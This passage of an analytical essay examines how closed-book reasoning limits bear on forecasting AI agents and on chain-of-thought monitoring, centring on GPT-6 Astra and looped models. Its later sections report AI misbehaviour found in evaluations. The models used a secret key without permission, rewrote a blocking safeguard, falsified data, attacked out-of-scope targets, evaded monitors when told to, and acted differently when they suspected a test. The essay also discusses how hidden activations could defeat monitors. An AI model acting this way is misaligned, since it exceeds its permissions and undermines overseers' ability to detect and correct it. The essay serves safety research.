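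By then an OpenAI model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics. Bubeck indicated that it had used written reasoning, without the proof-checking program Lean. The result refutes any claim that reasoning models can only repeat solutions they have seen. It doesn't show that the model could write out 255 moves without a mistake, which is a different skill. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told the magazine that he wants systems to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

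### Which evidence would refute which claim

People often combine several claims when they describe the limits of language models, and success with tools is relevant to only some of them.

| Claim | What would refute it | What success with tools shows |
|---|---|---|
| Training on "A is B" stores the fact in one direction only | A model that has seen only one order and gives the reverse from memory | Nothing, because the search engine finds the sentence from either end |
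| A model can't combine two stored facts in one forward pass | Right answers without CoT about facts that never appeared together | Nothing, because the agent writes down the bridge entity |
| A model can't carry out hundreds of steps in writing without an error | Long, correct solutions without code | Nothing, if the code carries out the steps |
| Language models can't make simple deductions | Correct deductions from facts in the prompt | A good deal, if the model makes the deduction itself |
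| Systems built on language models will fail at such tasks | Systems that do the tasks reliably | It refutes the claim for the tasks tested |

The claim about one-way storage has held up well when researchers control the training text. The claim that models cannot chain facts in one forward pass is false as a general statement, as tests without chain of thought have shown. Models clearly succeeded when Balesni and colleagues combined invented facts with real ones, and GPT-6 Astra can go well beyond two steps. It remains unclear how many facts a model can chain, and of what kind.

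The reversal curse was never good evidence that language models can't make simple deductions, because GPT-3 could already reverse a statement in its prompt almost every time without a tool. A correct answer after a search adds little evidence of this ability when the page already states the fact in the form the question needs.

The claim about whole systems matters most to users, and tools make the most difference to it. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) described Apple's puzzles as a more thorough version of the trick questions that expose models' failings. He cares mainly about whether the models are useful now, so a working system is enough for him. Chan says that anyone who calls a limit fundamental should explain why it doesn't already prevent the things that models do well, such as writing software, and why researchers won't overcome it.

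Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, explains why so many experiments fail to settle these claims. Wang distinguishes the content of the written reasoning, the network's internal states and the amount of computation, all of which change at once in an ordinary comparison of answers with and without chain of thought. Each side can therefore claim the improvement as support. Wang holds that a result favors one explanation over its rivals only when they predict different outcomes.

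### Artificial facts are a separate objection

Balesni and colleagues warn that apparent limits may be artefacts of an experiment. Researchers may put facts into a model in such an unnatural way that it fails to combine them, even though it could combine facts learned normally, still without tools or CoT. This is not an objection to closed-book tests, since their own successful test was closed-book and forbade written reasoning.

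Someone who objects to closed-book tests will want to give the model a search engine, but someone who suspects that the set-up is artificial needs a better closed-book test, because a search engine would hide whether the set-up caused the failure. The second objection applies to Apple's impossible river crossings, since no tool could have solved them.

Balesni and colleagues give reasons to doubt their own set-up. Each bridge entity appeared in two single facts and one two-hop question, and earlier work on small transformers had found that the ratio between these two kinds of training example strongly affects whether a network learns to chain facts or memorises the answers. GPT-4o also did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini on the questions with CoT, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service may teach new facts less well to the larger model. However, they found that the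 learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases did not explain the gap between wholly invented chains and chains with one real fact.

The same objection is weaker against the reversal curse, which researchers have found in both pretrained and fine-tuned models. But the training method does seem to matter for two-hop questions, so a score of zero on invented chains is less informative about what a model can do with facts it learned in pretraining.

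## What do closed-book limits tell us about future agents?

Forecasters have often used failures in closed-book tests to predict what later systems would be unable to do, and we can now check some of those predictions.

### How past predictions turned out

Leo Gao turned his January 2023 prediction into two questions that a model had to answer without chain of thought by 2026. The easier one was to add uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). The harder one was to name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead).

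Greenblatt asked models from 2025 both questions. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered 168 in all 128 attempts. Two older Anthropic models also always got it right when the prompt contained ten worked examples or repeated the question five times. On the harder question, Gemini named lead 80% of the time with filler tokens and 20% without them, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed every time. Greenblatt concluded that Gao had been wrong on both questions, though he suspects that Gao didn't mean to allow worked examples in the prompt.

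The harder question is the better test because the model must compute the sum before it can look up the element. Gemini answered only 36% of a larger set of such questions correctly. Gao had identified a real weakness, though the best model had partly overcome it by his deadline. But a model that can work in writing can note 76 and 6, add them, and name element 82, so even if Gao had been right, his result would have been almost no evidence about agents.

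Critics of language models drew wider conclusions from the reversal curse. When Berglund and colleagues published it in 2023, Marcus asked whether anyone could still say artificial general intelligence was close. He wrote that a system with this flaw had "no business running all the world's software" and that the field needed new ideas. He compared the result to a counterexample in mathematics, where the number 9 is enough to refute the claim that all odd numbers are prime.

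The comparison is evidence against the claim that language models reliably learn symmetric relations, but it doesn't predict how well they will handle software. A programmer's assistant usually has the code in its prompt, and models could already reverse a statement given in the prompt in 2023. By September 2026, writers at the newsletter Latent Space had used more than 20 billion tokens on practical tasks, and their *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described the model as able to deploy and debug entire systems.

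Marcus's prediction in a footnote about Bing, that a search-backed model would have trouble with made-up facts, is easier to check. The nearest later test is *LiveBrowseComp*, where search raised several models from under 2% to between 28% and 43% on newly published facts. Search therefore helped a lot with facts the models had not learned in training, but the agents still missed more than half of the questions. Marcus can also argue that search engines and code are the new mechanisms he asked for, since he had suggested combining neural networks with symbolic software.

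He had been in a similar dispute before. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* argued that most of the flaws Marcus had listed in GPT models disappeared in later versions, so such lists are a poor guide to the future. Marcus granted that later models were more likely to get any given example right, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. Both positions can be true, but an "underlying problem" gives a forecaster nothing specific to predict until someone names the next failure and a date, as Gao did.

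Predictions about why models fail have been more accurate. In the forum discussion of Berglund and colleagues' paper, a commenter suggested that the reversal curse came from training models to predict text in only one direction. Later experiments with masked and reversed training supported this explanation.

### One model, two time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizons for agents with tools, using the same kind of curve as the no-CoT time horizon. In its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents work through multi-step tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with six runs per task. Most of the human completion times come from paid professionals with about five years of experience.

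The longest time horizon METR had measured by the start of 2026 was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. In November, METR updated its results with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The table compares this with Astra's results when it had to answer immediately. The scores on the right, apart from the time horizon, come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

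| GPT-6 Astra | Answering at once | Free to reason and act over many steps |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task, in human time | About 19 minutes (8 minutes to 1 hour) | About a working week |
| Maths | 77% on competition problems | 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which is much harder |
| Abstract puzzles | 55% on ARC-AGI-2 | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the series |

If a working week is 40 hours, METR's horizon is about 126 times the no-CoT horizon. That ratio is very uncertain, because ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The 40 hours could then be as low as 17 or as high as 92, and dividing by the two ends of the no-CoT range gives ratios from 17 to 690. METR's doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version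 of the analysis.

The two measures also use different tasks, and the same proportional increase in time horizon can be harder to achieve at some points on the scale than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 software tasks. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for models, so a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If no-CoT tasks behave the same way, which Fithian didn't test, then the increase from GPT-5.5's 3 minutes to Astra's 19 or so was a smaller improvement than it looks.

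A forecaster could use an uncertain ratio if it were the same across models, but there is little evidence that it is. Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon with tools at the time, yet the older Opus 4 beat it at combining two stored facts without chain of thought.

Astra's fitted no-CoT curve, with a horizon of 18.7 minutes and a slope of 0.554, gives a 93% chance of success on a task that takes a person ten seconds. At that rate, an agent that had to get 100 such steps right in a row, with no notes and no second tries, would succeed less than once in a thousand attempts. A working week contains 14,400 such steps, yet Astra can finish some week-long tasks because it writes things down, runs code and corrects its mistakes, which the no-CoT score doesn't measure.

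Forecasters who extrapolated from agents themselves came closer. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a METR researcher's January 2026 forecast for the end of the year. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied just under 20 hours, but the researcher raised the forecast to 24 hours, with an 80% chance of staying below about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. A working week is at the top of the researcher's range, so the median was too low by less than a factor of two. *Think Fast*, the paper behind *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, made a worse forecast. It expected no-CoT horizons to reach 7 minutes by 2028, but they had probably done so by September 2026.

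### Why forecasters count tools and scaffolding separately

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and runs it in a loop. Before METR measures a new model, it does what is called capability elicitation: it tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, picks a suitable scaffold and fixes failures that have nothing to do with ability. It then runs the model on a separate, larger set of tasks. Without elicitation, a low score might reflect a badly formatted tool call, and fixing the format later would look like an improvement in the model.

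Scaffolds can improve after a model's training has ended. OpenAI released a faster version of its Codex scaffold alongside Astra, and reported that the two together finished tasks on a web-browsing benchmark 1.9 times as fast as its previous model did. A forecaster would want to know how much of the speedup came from the scaffold, because it might speed up other models too.

Recent data suggest that skill at using many written steps also improves separately from what a model can do in one pass. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models on its own code, which measures how badly each model predicts unseen text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Draganover (2026) reports in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought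 monitorability* that models with lower pretraining loss are consistently better at working without chain of thought. One would therefore expect agents' progress to have sped up sharply in 2026 as well.

General measures of capability show no such jump. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note suggesting that this may be because models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Conversely, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, wrote in December 2026 that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly raised scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, while pretraining loss barely changed.

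The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist reports in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that almost all of the change came from OpenAI's models. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. It looks to nostalgebraist as though both companies made the same change in training, a year apart.

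A test that forbids tools and written steps leaves out one of the main sources of recent progress. A right answer on such a test is also stronger evidence about agents than a wrong one. If a model can answer a question at once, an agent built on it usually can too, although a wrong tool result sometimes leads small models to abandon a right answer. If the model fails, the agent may still succeed, and how often depends on what the task needs. Tools added only 8 points to Seed 2.0's score on Humanity's Last Exam but 49 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's on BrowseComp, where much of the difficulty is finding pages.

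### Where closed-book limits still matter

Looking things up takes time. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Astra is also much better than Sol at combining facts without CoT, so it may need fewer written steps, but faster software or better planning could explain the shorter time equally well.

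Look-ups also cost money. Latent Space puts the price of running Astra as an agent at under $6 an hour, so a ten-second search costs less than two cents. That is trivial for one research question, but a service that had to run a search for each of a million daily queries would pay up to $17,000 a day. A model that already knew the answers would be worth a lot to that service.

Reliability is a stronger reason to keep the closed-book results. Astra's no-CoT horizon is about 19 minutes at a 50% success rate but only about 1.5 minutes at 80%. An agent makes many small unwritten judgments, such as which search result to open, and a wrong one can misdirect the steps that follow. Retrying helps only with some failures. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest,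 the only group where retrying would help.

Even for tasks that can't be divided up, closed-book limits matter only in some cases. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair uncovers a new fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. Such work can't be shared out, but one agent can still do it step by step and keep notes, so a weak forward pass need not stop it. Tasks are harder when they depend on a judgment that nobody knows how to break into written steps, such as sensing that an argument is subtly wrong.

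### Tasks without a checkable answer

Those cases may limit agents more than anything a closed-book test measures. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. They had leading agents do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues still expect capabilities to improve quickly and plan to repeat the exercise with newer models and better scaffolds.

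METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), offers similar evidence. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's employees do, and none met Epoch's standard for that work.

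The usual explanation for this gap is that reinforcement learning needs a score, which is easy to compute for a program or a proof and hard to compute for a research direction that may take years to produce results. If this is right, search and written steps won't close the gap by themselves. They give an agent more information and more room to reason, but they don't help it judge which of two plausible plans is better.

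The size of the gap is harder to establish. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmark trends predict. The predicted horizons are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. But Naam estimated them by converting scores on the Epoch index into METR horizons, so some of the mismatch may come from the conversion. Besides being hard to check, real work depends on colleagues, old decisions and half-documented code, which METR's tasks deliberately leave out.

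### From a failed test to a forecast

A forecaster who wants to use a closed-book failure should first describe it as narrowly as the evidence allows. "The model can't name the person if it has only read the fact in sentences that put the name first" is usable, but "The model can't reason" is too broad, because it includes tasks that the same model does well.

The forecaster next asks which effect of tools would remove the limit: a fact in the prompt, a written intermediate result, or more computation. Experiments that change one of these at a time are the best guide. The forecaster then estimates the expense, delay and new errors that the tools would bring, and whether the system's users can accept them.

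| Limit | What removes it | Price of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls a fact in one order only | The fact in the prompt | A search, a page that contains the fact, and a model that knows to look |
| Fails to chain several stored facts | A written intermediate result | At least one written step per link, each of which can go wrong |
| Slips on a sum or puzzle it usually gets right | More computation | Extra tokens and a short delay |
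| Misjudges which research idea is worth pursuing | No known effect of tools | Unknown |

Suppose a pharmacy chain in 2023 wanted to know whether an assistant would ever be able to name the brands that contain a given ingredient. The model has read only package leaflets, which name the brand before its ingredients. Given the reversal curse, we would expect it to fail from memory, and a model trained only on those leaflets would probably still fail today. A searchable drug catalogue removes the problem for perhaps two cents a question. The assistant might still guess without looking, so the chain should have its software run the search every time. The chain could then forecast that the assistant would work at the counter within a year or two, whether or not models overcome the reversal curse.

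If the chain were instead about when the assistant could decide which new drug to develop, the same procedure would stop at the second step. Even if the assistant could read every catalogue and write as much as it liked, it would have no quick way to find out whether its choice was good. The forecaster would need other evidence, such as how expert reviewers rate the next round of agents' research.

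## Do safety arguments that rely on weak latent reasoning still hold?

An agent that can take notes and call tools gets around most of the limits on a single forward pass, so forecasters can often ignore them. Some safety researchers, however, have been relying on those limits, because if a model can't work out a harmful plan without writing it down, people who read its chain of thought have a chance to stop the plan.

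In CoT monitoring, an automated system, usually another language model, reads a model's chain of thought and flags signs that the model intends to misbehave. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or have a person look at it.

### The argument and its premises

Korbak and colleagues, a group of about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, made the case for CoT monitoring in July 2025. Their argument has four parts:

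1. The most serious harms, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, take a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on earlier ones.
2. A single forward pass is too short for such a chain.
3. The model must therefore write some of the chain as text.
4. People, or models working for them, can understand that text.

The last claim rests on pretraining, which teaches models to use words much as people do.

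Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the argument guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears as text, so the written part could look harmless while the incriminating part stays in the activations. They also call it an open question whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work.

A model needs a chain of thought on tasks hard enough that it fails without one, but on easier tasks it may still write out its reasoning from habit. Models that cheat on a task have often written things like "Let's hack" first, but nobody knows how many of them needed to. Monitoring that relies on habit can catch real misbehaviour, but it gives no assurance about a model that writes nothing suspicious.

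The distinction helps explain a dispute over whether chains of thought accurately report a model's reasoning. In many experiments, a model uses a hint in the prompt to answer a question but gives other reasons in its chain of thought. In his talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak argued that such results overstate the problem, because researchers focus too much on tasks that models can do without a chain of thought. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier work in which the chain of thought became a necessary part of the computation on hard tasks, so models had to reveal their reasoning.

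*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) turns the argument into the outline of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer first shows that the model has no dangerous abilities without its chain of thought, and then that monitors can detect any dangerous ability that a chain of thought adds. The chain of thought doesn't have to be a full record of the model's reasoning, because tests for the first part already cover whatever the model can do without writing out its reasoning. Any route to catastrophe that involves no readable reasoning needs a separate argument.

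### What two-hop failures seemed to prove

Two-hop questions looked like good evidence that a forward pass is too short for complex reasoning. Balesni and colleagues point out that chaining two facts is a very basic ability. If models could never do it without writing out the steps, they would presumably also need to write out the much longer reasoning required to cause serious harm.

Models scored zero on chains made entirely of invented facts, but they did combine an invented fact with a real one. The paper warns that the zero scores alone might have suggested, misleadingly, that oversight by reading the chain of thought is highly reliable.

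Even if models had kept failing two-hop tests, this would have been weak evidence about harm, because the tests ask a model to recall two pieces of trivia from its weights. Balesni and colleagues note that a model reasoning about how to exploit a flaw in its reward, or how to look well behaved in a test, may have most of the relevant facts in its prompt. Greenblatt's test with tables of facts showed that models are much better at chaining facts in the prompt, so closed-book scores make models look safer than they are.

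Balesni and colleagues now recommend directly testing an agent together with its monitor. Researchers would give the agent a realistic task in which it could misbehave, have another model monitor its chain of thought, and count how often the monitor catches misbehaviour.

### Why success with tools changes little

An agent's queries and search results all pass through text that people can read, so its success is not evidence of latent reasoning ability. That success neither strengthens nor weakens the claim that a forward pass is too short for a long plan.

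Tool use also lets a monitor see an agent's actions as well as its chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that highly destructive actions would often be incriminating enough for a monitor to flag without seeing any chain of thought. Subtler misbehaviour is harder to detect. For example, deliberately poor work on safety research could look just like honest mistakes.

However, tools weaken the other premises. An agent that works for days writes more than anyone can read. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports one researcher's view that people can't realistically monitor AI agents without using more AI. The safety argument then has to assume that people can trust another model to read the reasoning for them.

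An agent with tools may also need less reasoning to cause harm. In one simulated case in the system card, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a service's secret key and used it to read messages as that service, without asking for permission. In another, it rewrote a safeguard that blocked a change the user wanted to deploy. Neither required a long plan. Monitoring could still catch both because they were visible in the model's actions, not because the model had to reason in writing first.

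### When safety rests on missing knowledge

Tools weaken safety arguments far more when those arguments depend on what a model doesn't know. For example, a developer may argue that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon because it never learned the relevant science. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested a way to make this true by removing such material from the training text.

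Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. A keyword filter checked every document, and its strictest version removed any with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the pretraining text. Filtering didn't harm the models' other abilities. The filtered models had little of the unwanted knowledge, and they resisted relearning it through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, broke down more than ten times sooner.

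O'Brien and colleagues then wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models lacked the knowledge to answer them, but did well when the prompt included the right abstract, an improvement that 10,000 steps of training had not produced.

The researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, so the test measures reading, not the ability to carry out a project. The test also supplied the right passage, which a real agent would have to find. O'Brien and colleagues add that if a search tool can find the information, a person usually could too, so the model offers limited extra help.

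A second safeguard, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's activations when it processes dangerous material. It stopped the models from using the supplied abstracts, but no combination of defences held up when the researchers both trained a model further and gave it the text. Developers who run a model only on their own servers could also give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material.

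An agent may therefore be able to obtain knowledge that its underlying model lacks. A safety case would have to show that the agent can't do so, given its tools and the information available to search.

### Memory that nobody can read

Search leaves the argument for CoT monitoring mostly intact because its results arrive as text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show why a memory that stores activations would break the argument. The model could read an item from the memory, compute with it and write the result back for a later pass to continue from. Each item could then contain the result of more and more computation that nobody has seen.

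For the 60-layer network with an opaque serial depth of 5,160 steps, 1,000 rounds of reading and writing would allow a chain of about 5.2 million steps. Researchers could still limit the chain's length by counting the rounds, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues think the limit would probably be too high to be reassuring.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) raises the similar risk that agents might exchange activations instead of written messages. It proposes that companies share evidence on how monitorability varies with a model's design and training.

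A looped transformer might also pass results from token to token without putting them into words, if its first loop could read activations saved from the last loop at an earlier position. A limit on loops per token would then not limit the whole chain of reasoning. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra works like this.

### How much harder is Astra to monitor?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests, a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint in the prompt changed Astra's answer or whether Astra tried to cheat on a programming task. OpenAI then checks whether the monitor is right. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning.

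OpenAI attributes most of the drop to shorter chains of thought, some empty or nearly empty, which often leave out the evidence that a monitor needs. The company told Axios that it hadn't intended this. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, much of the gap disappeared, but it remained in a few tests. In one of these, the prompts for health questions included a patient's opinion. The opinion changed Astra's answers, but Astra's chain of thought gave a rationale that seemed independent of the opinion.

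The UK AI Security Institute found a different change, estimating Astra's no-CoT horizon in maths at about 30 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute acknowledges that some of the problems may have appeared in Astra's training, which would inflate its score.

Short chains of thought mostly reflect a weaker tendency to write, which a developer may be able to reverse by training the model differently or making it reason for longer. But the longer no-CoT horizon means Astra no longer needs to write on many tasks where Sol did. Making Astra write more on those tasks would give monitors more text without guaranteeing that it contained the reasoning that mattered.

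The horizon is also a poor guide to how safe a model is, because it marks a 50% chance of success, and for a catastrophic act even 1% would matter. On the curve that researchers fitted to Astra's scores, with a horizon of 18.7 minutes and a slope of 0.554, success falls to 1% when

$$\left(\frac{t}{18.7}\right)^{0.554} = 99$$

which gives a task of about 75,000 minutes, or more than 1,200 hours. Astra surely can't do seven months of a person's work in one forward pass, and the curve is unreliable that far out. A developer therefore can't read off a safe length from a time horizon, and would have to test the dangerous tasks themselves, as Schulz proposes.

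There is good evidence that Astra still has to write out harder reasoning. OpenAI gave it maths problems that it solves only by writing at least 1,000 tokens, and a monitor with access to everything detected the work every time. When instructed to avoid detection, Astra escaped monitors more often than Sol, but OpenAI found no sign that it could conceal reasoning a task required. OpenAI concludes that the risk may be largely limited to misbehaviour that takes little reasoning. That is reassuring about long plans, but more tasks now take Astra little reasoning.

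The readability of the reasoning also matters. The UK institute found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than earlier OpenAI models and uses more phrases whose meaning is unclear, though people can still generally follow it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes easy ways to track this by having a model score whether a reader can follow a chain of thought and whether it covers the reasoning behind the answer.

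### Better behaved but harder to check

OpenAI also found that Astra was better aligned than Sol, or more likely to act as its developer and users intend. The company replayed 54,218 programming tasks from its own staff with each model and had a monitor grade the model's actions. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

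A model that is harder to monitor might receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. This probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because serious misbehaviour of this kind usually shows in actions, and monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol in OpenAI's other tests. Astra also showed signs of suspecting it was being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, against 2.8% for Sol, and it may behave better when it suspects this. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model expressed this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But that comparison can't exclude suspicions that a model didn't write down, and those are becoming harder to check.

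Outside testers reported mixed results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo warned that the low rates are not substantial evidence either way, because Astra so often recognised that it was being tested. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, the UK institute found that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. In the runs most likely to go wrong, Astra's chain of thought always included a discussion of what was in scope, which a monitor could have read.

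OpenAI treats good alignment as its main protection and monitoring as an extra layer. This position is coherent, but it makes the safety case harder for outsiders to check. Part of the evidence that a model is well aligned comes from reading its reasoning, so if the reasoning becomes harder to monitor, that evidence gets weaker too.

### The argument over Astra's design

After The Information reported that Astra uses looping, critics objected to the design. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that, if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that people could reconstruct how OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July largely because they could read the models' chains of thought.

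Pachocki answered with his rough limit on Astra's depth and wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" (TNW, 2026). He expects monitoring to become harder, but for reasons that don't depend on changes in design. The system card supports him on one point, reporting that Astra is much better than Sol at following instructions about how to word its chain of thought, which makes that chain of thought less trustworthy as evidence. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the design isn't the cause, and found that the ability to follow such instructions rose together with the ability to work without a chain of thought.

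Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, calls looping "just a tiny architectural tweak" and argues that it doesn't necessarily hide a model's reasoning. He is right that a looped model can still write a chain of thought, but the tweak matters for safety because a developer could easily extend it.

Greenblatt's concern is of that kind. OpenAI has set the loop count low for now, but according to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, it could raise the count "with trivial effort" under competitive pressure. The same post reports that Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood Research, was among those who worried that OpenAI had started a race towards models with more and more loops. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the effects of AI, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry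 standard.

The 2025 paper by Korbak, Pachocki, Greenblatt, Shlegeris, Kokotajlo and others recommended that developers publish monitorability results for each model, and suggested that they explain any decision to release a design whose chain of thought can't be monitored. OpenAI has published detailed results for Astra, including unflattering ones, but not the design or the number of loops, so outsiders can't tell whether Greenblatt's worry is justified.

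If Pachocki is right that better pretraining increases latent ability by itself, avoiding looped designs would slow the loss of monitorability but not stop it. The two views are compatible, since a model could gain latent ability from both better pretraining and looping.

### Tests on models with hidden reasoning

Researchers outside OpenAI can't change the number of loops in Astra, but they can in some small open models. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) used two versions of ByteDance's looped model Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights. They compared Ouro's usual four loops with six and eight.

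In five of the eight tasks, the prompt presented the right answer as the user's guess. A monitor then judged whether the chain of thought showed that the model relied on the guess. The score has to allow for the model finding the right answer by itself. If a model gets 40% of questions right without the guess and 80% with it, at least half of its right answers with the guess are due to the guess, so the monitor should flag at least half of them. If the monitor flags 30% of those right answers, the score is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%.

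In stress tests that discouraged the model from mentioning the guess, monitorability fell with more loops in three of the tasks. The table gives the smaller model's scores in one of these tests.

| Type of question | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The other five tasks showed weaker or different trends. The drops in monitorability didn't come simply from the model doing worse with extra loops, since its accuracy held up on most tasks and changes in accuracy didn't track changes in monitorability. In some examples, the deeper model treated the guess as a separate check on its own answer, or left the guess out.

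Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth, and found no evidence that the looped ones were systematically less monitorable. This comparison is noisier because the models also differ in their training. Both results come from small models, and the first comes from a single model family run with more loops than it normally uses. They suggest adding loops to a given model can make it harder to monitor, but knowing a model is looped isn't enough to predict how monitorable it will be.

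Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, studied models that replace the written chain of thought with activations. They trained one-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.2 to rely on a correct answer that the user suggests, then compared ways of detecting when the suggestion had changed the model's answer.

Reading a written chain of thought worked well on maths problems because the steps often didn't lead to the model's answer. If the steps come to 54 and the model answers 60, the 60 must have come from something other than those steps. On common-sense questions, several lines of reasoning can support the same answer, so a monitor had less evidence. Probes, which are small classifiers that read the network's activations as it produces the answer, worked most consistently. They worked whether the model reasoned in words, in activations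 or not at all. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task, and on how much access the monitor had to the network's internals, than on the form of the reasoning.

Probes could therefore replace only part of what monitors lose when a model's reasoning no longer appears in the text. A probe needs labelled examples of the behaviour it should detect, and the researchers could get these by running each question with and without the suggestion. Nobody has such examples for a kind of misbehaviour that hasn't happened yet. A probe also detects only the behaviour it was trained on, whereas a written chain of thought can reveal a plan that nobody thought to look for. And only people with access to the network's activations can use a probe, which excludes outside testers of most leading models.

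OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating. It also says it won't accept further loss of monitorability beyond a limit, which it has not specified, unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.
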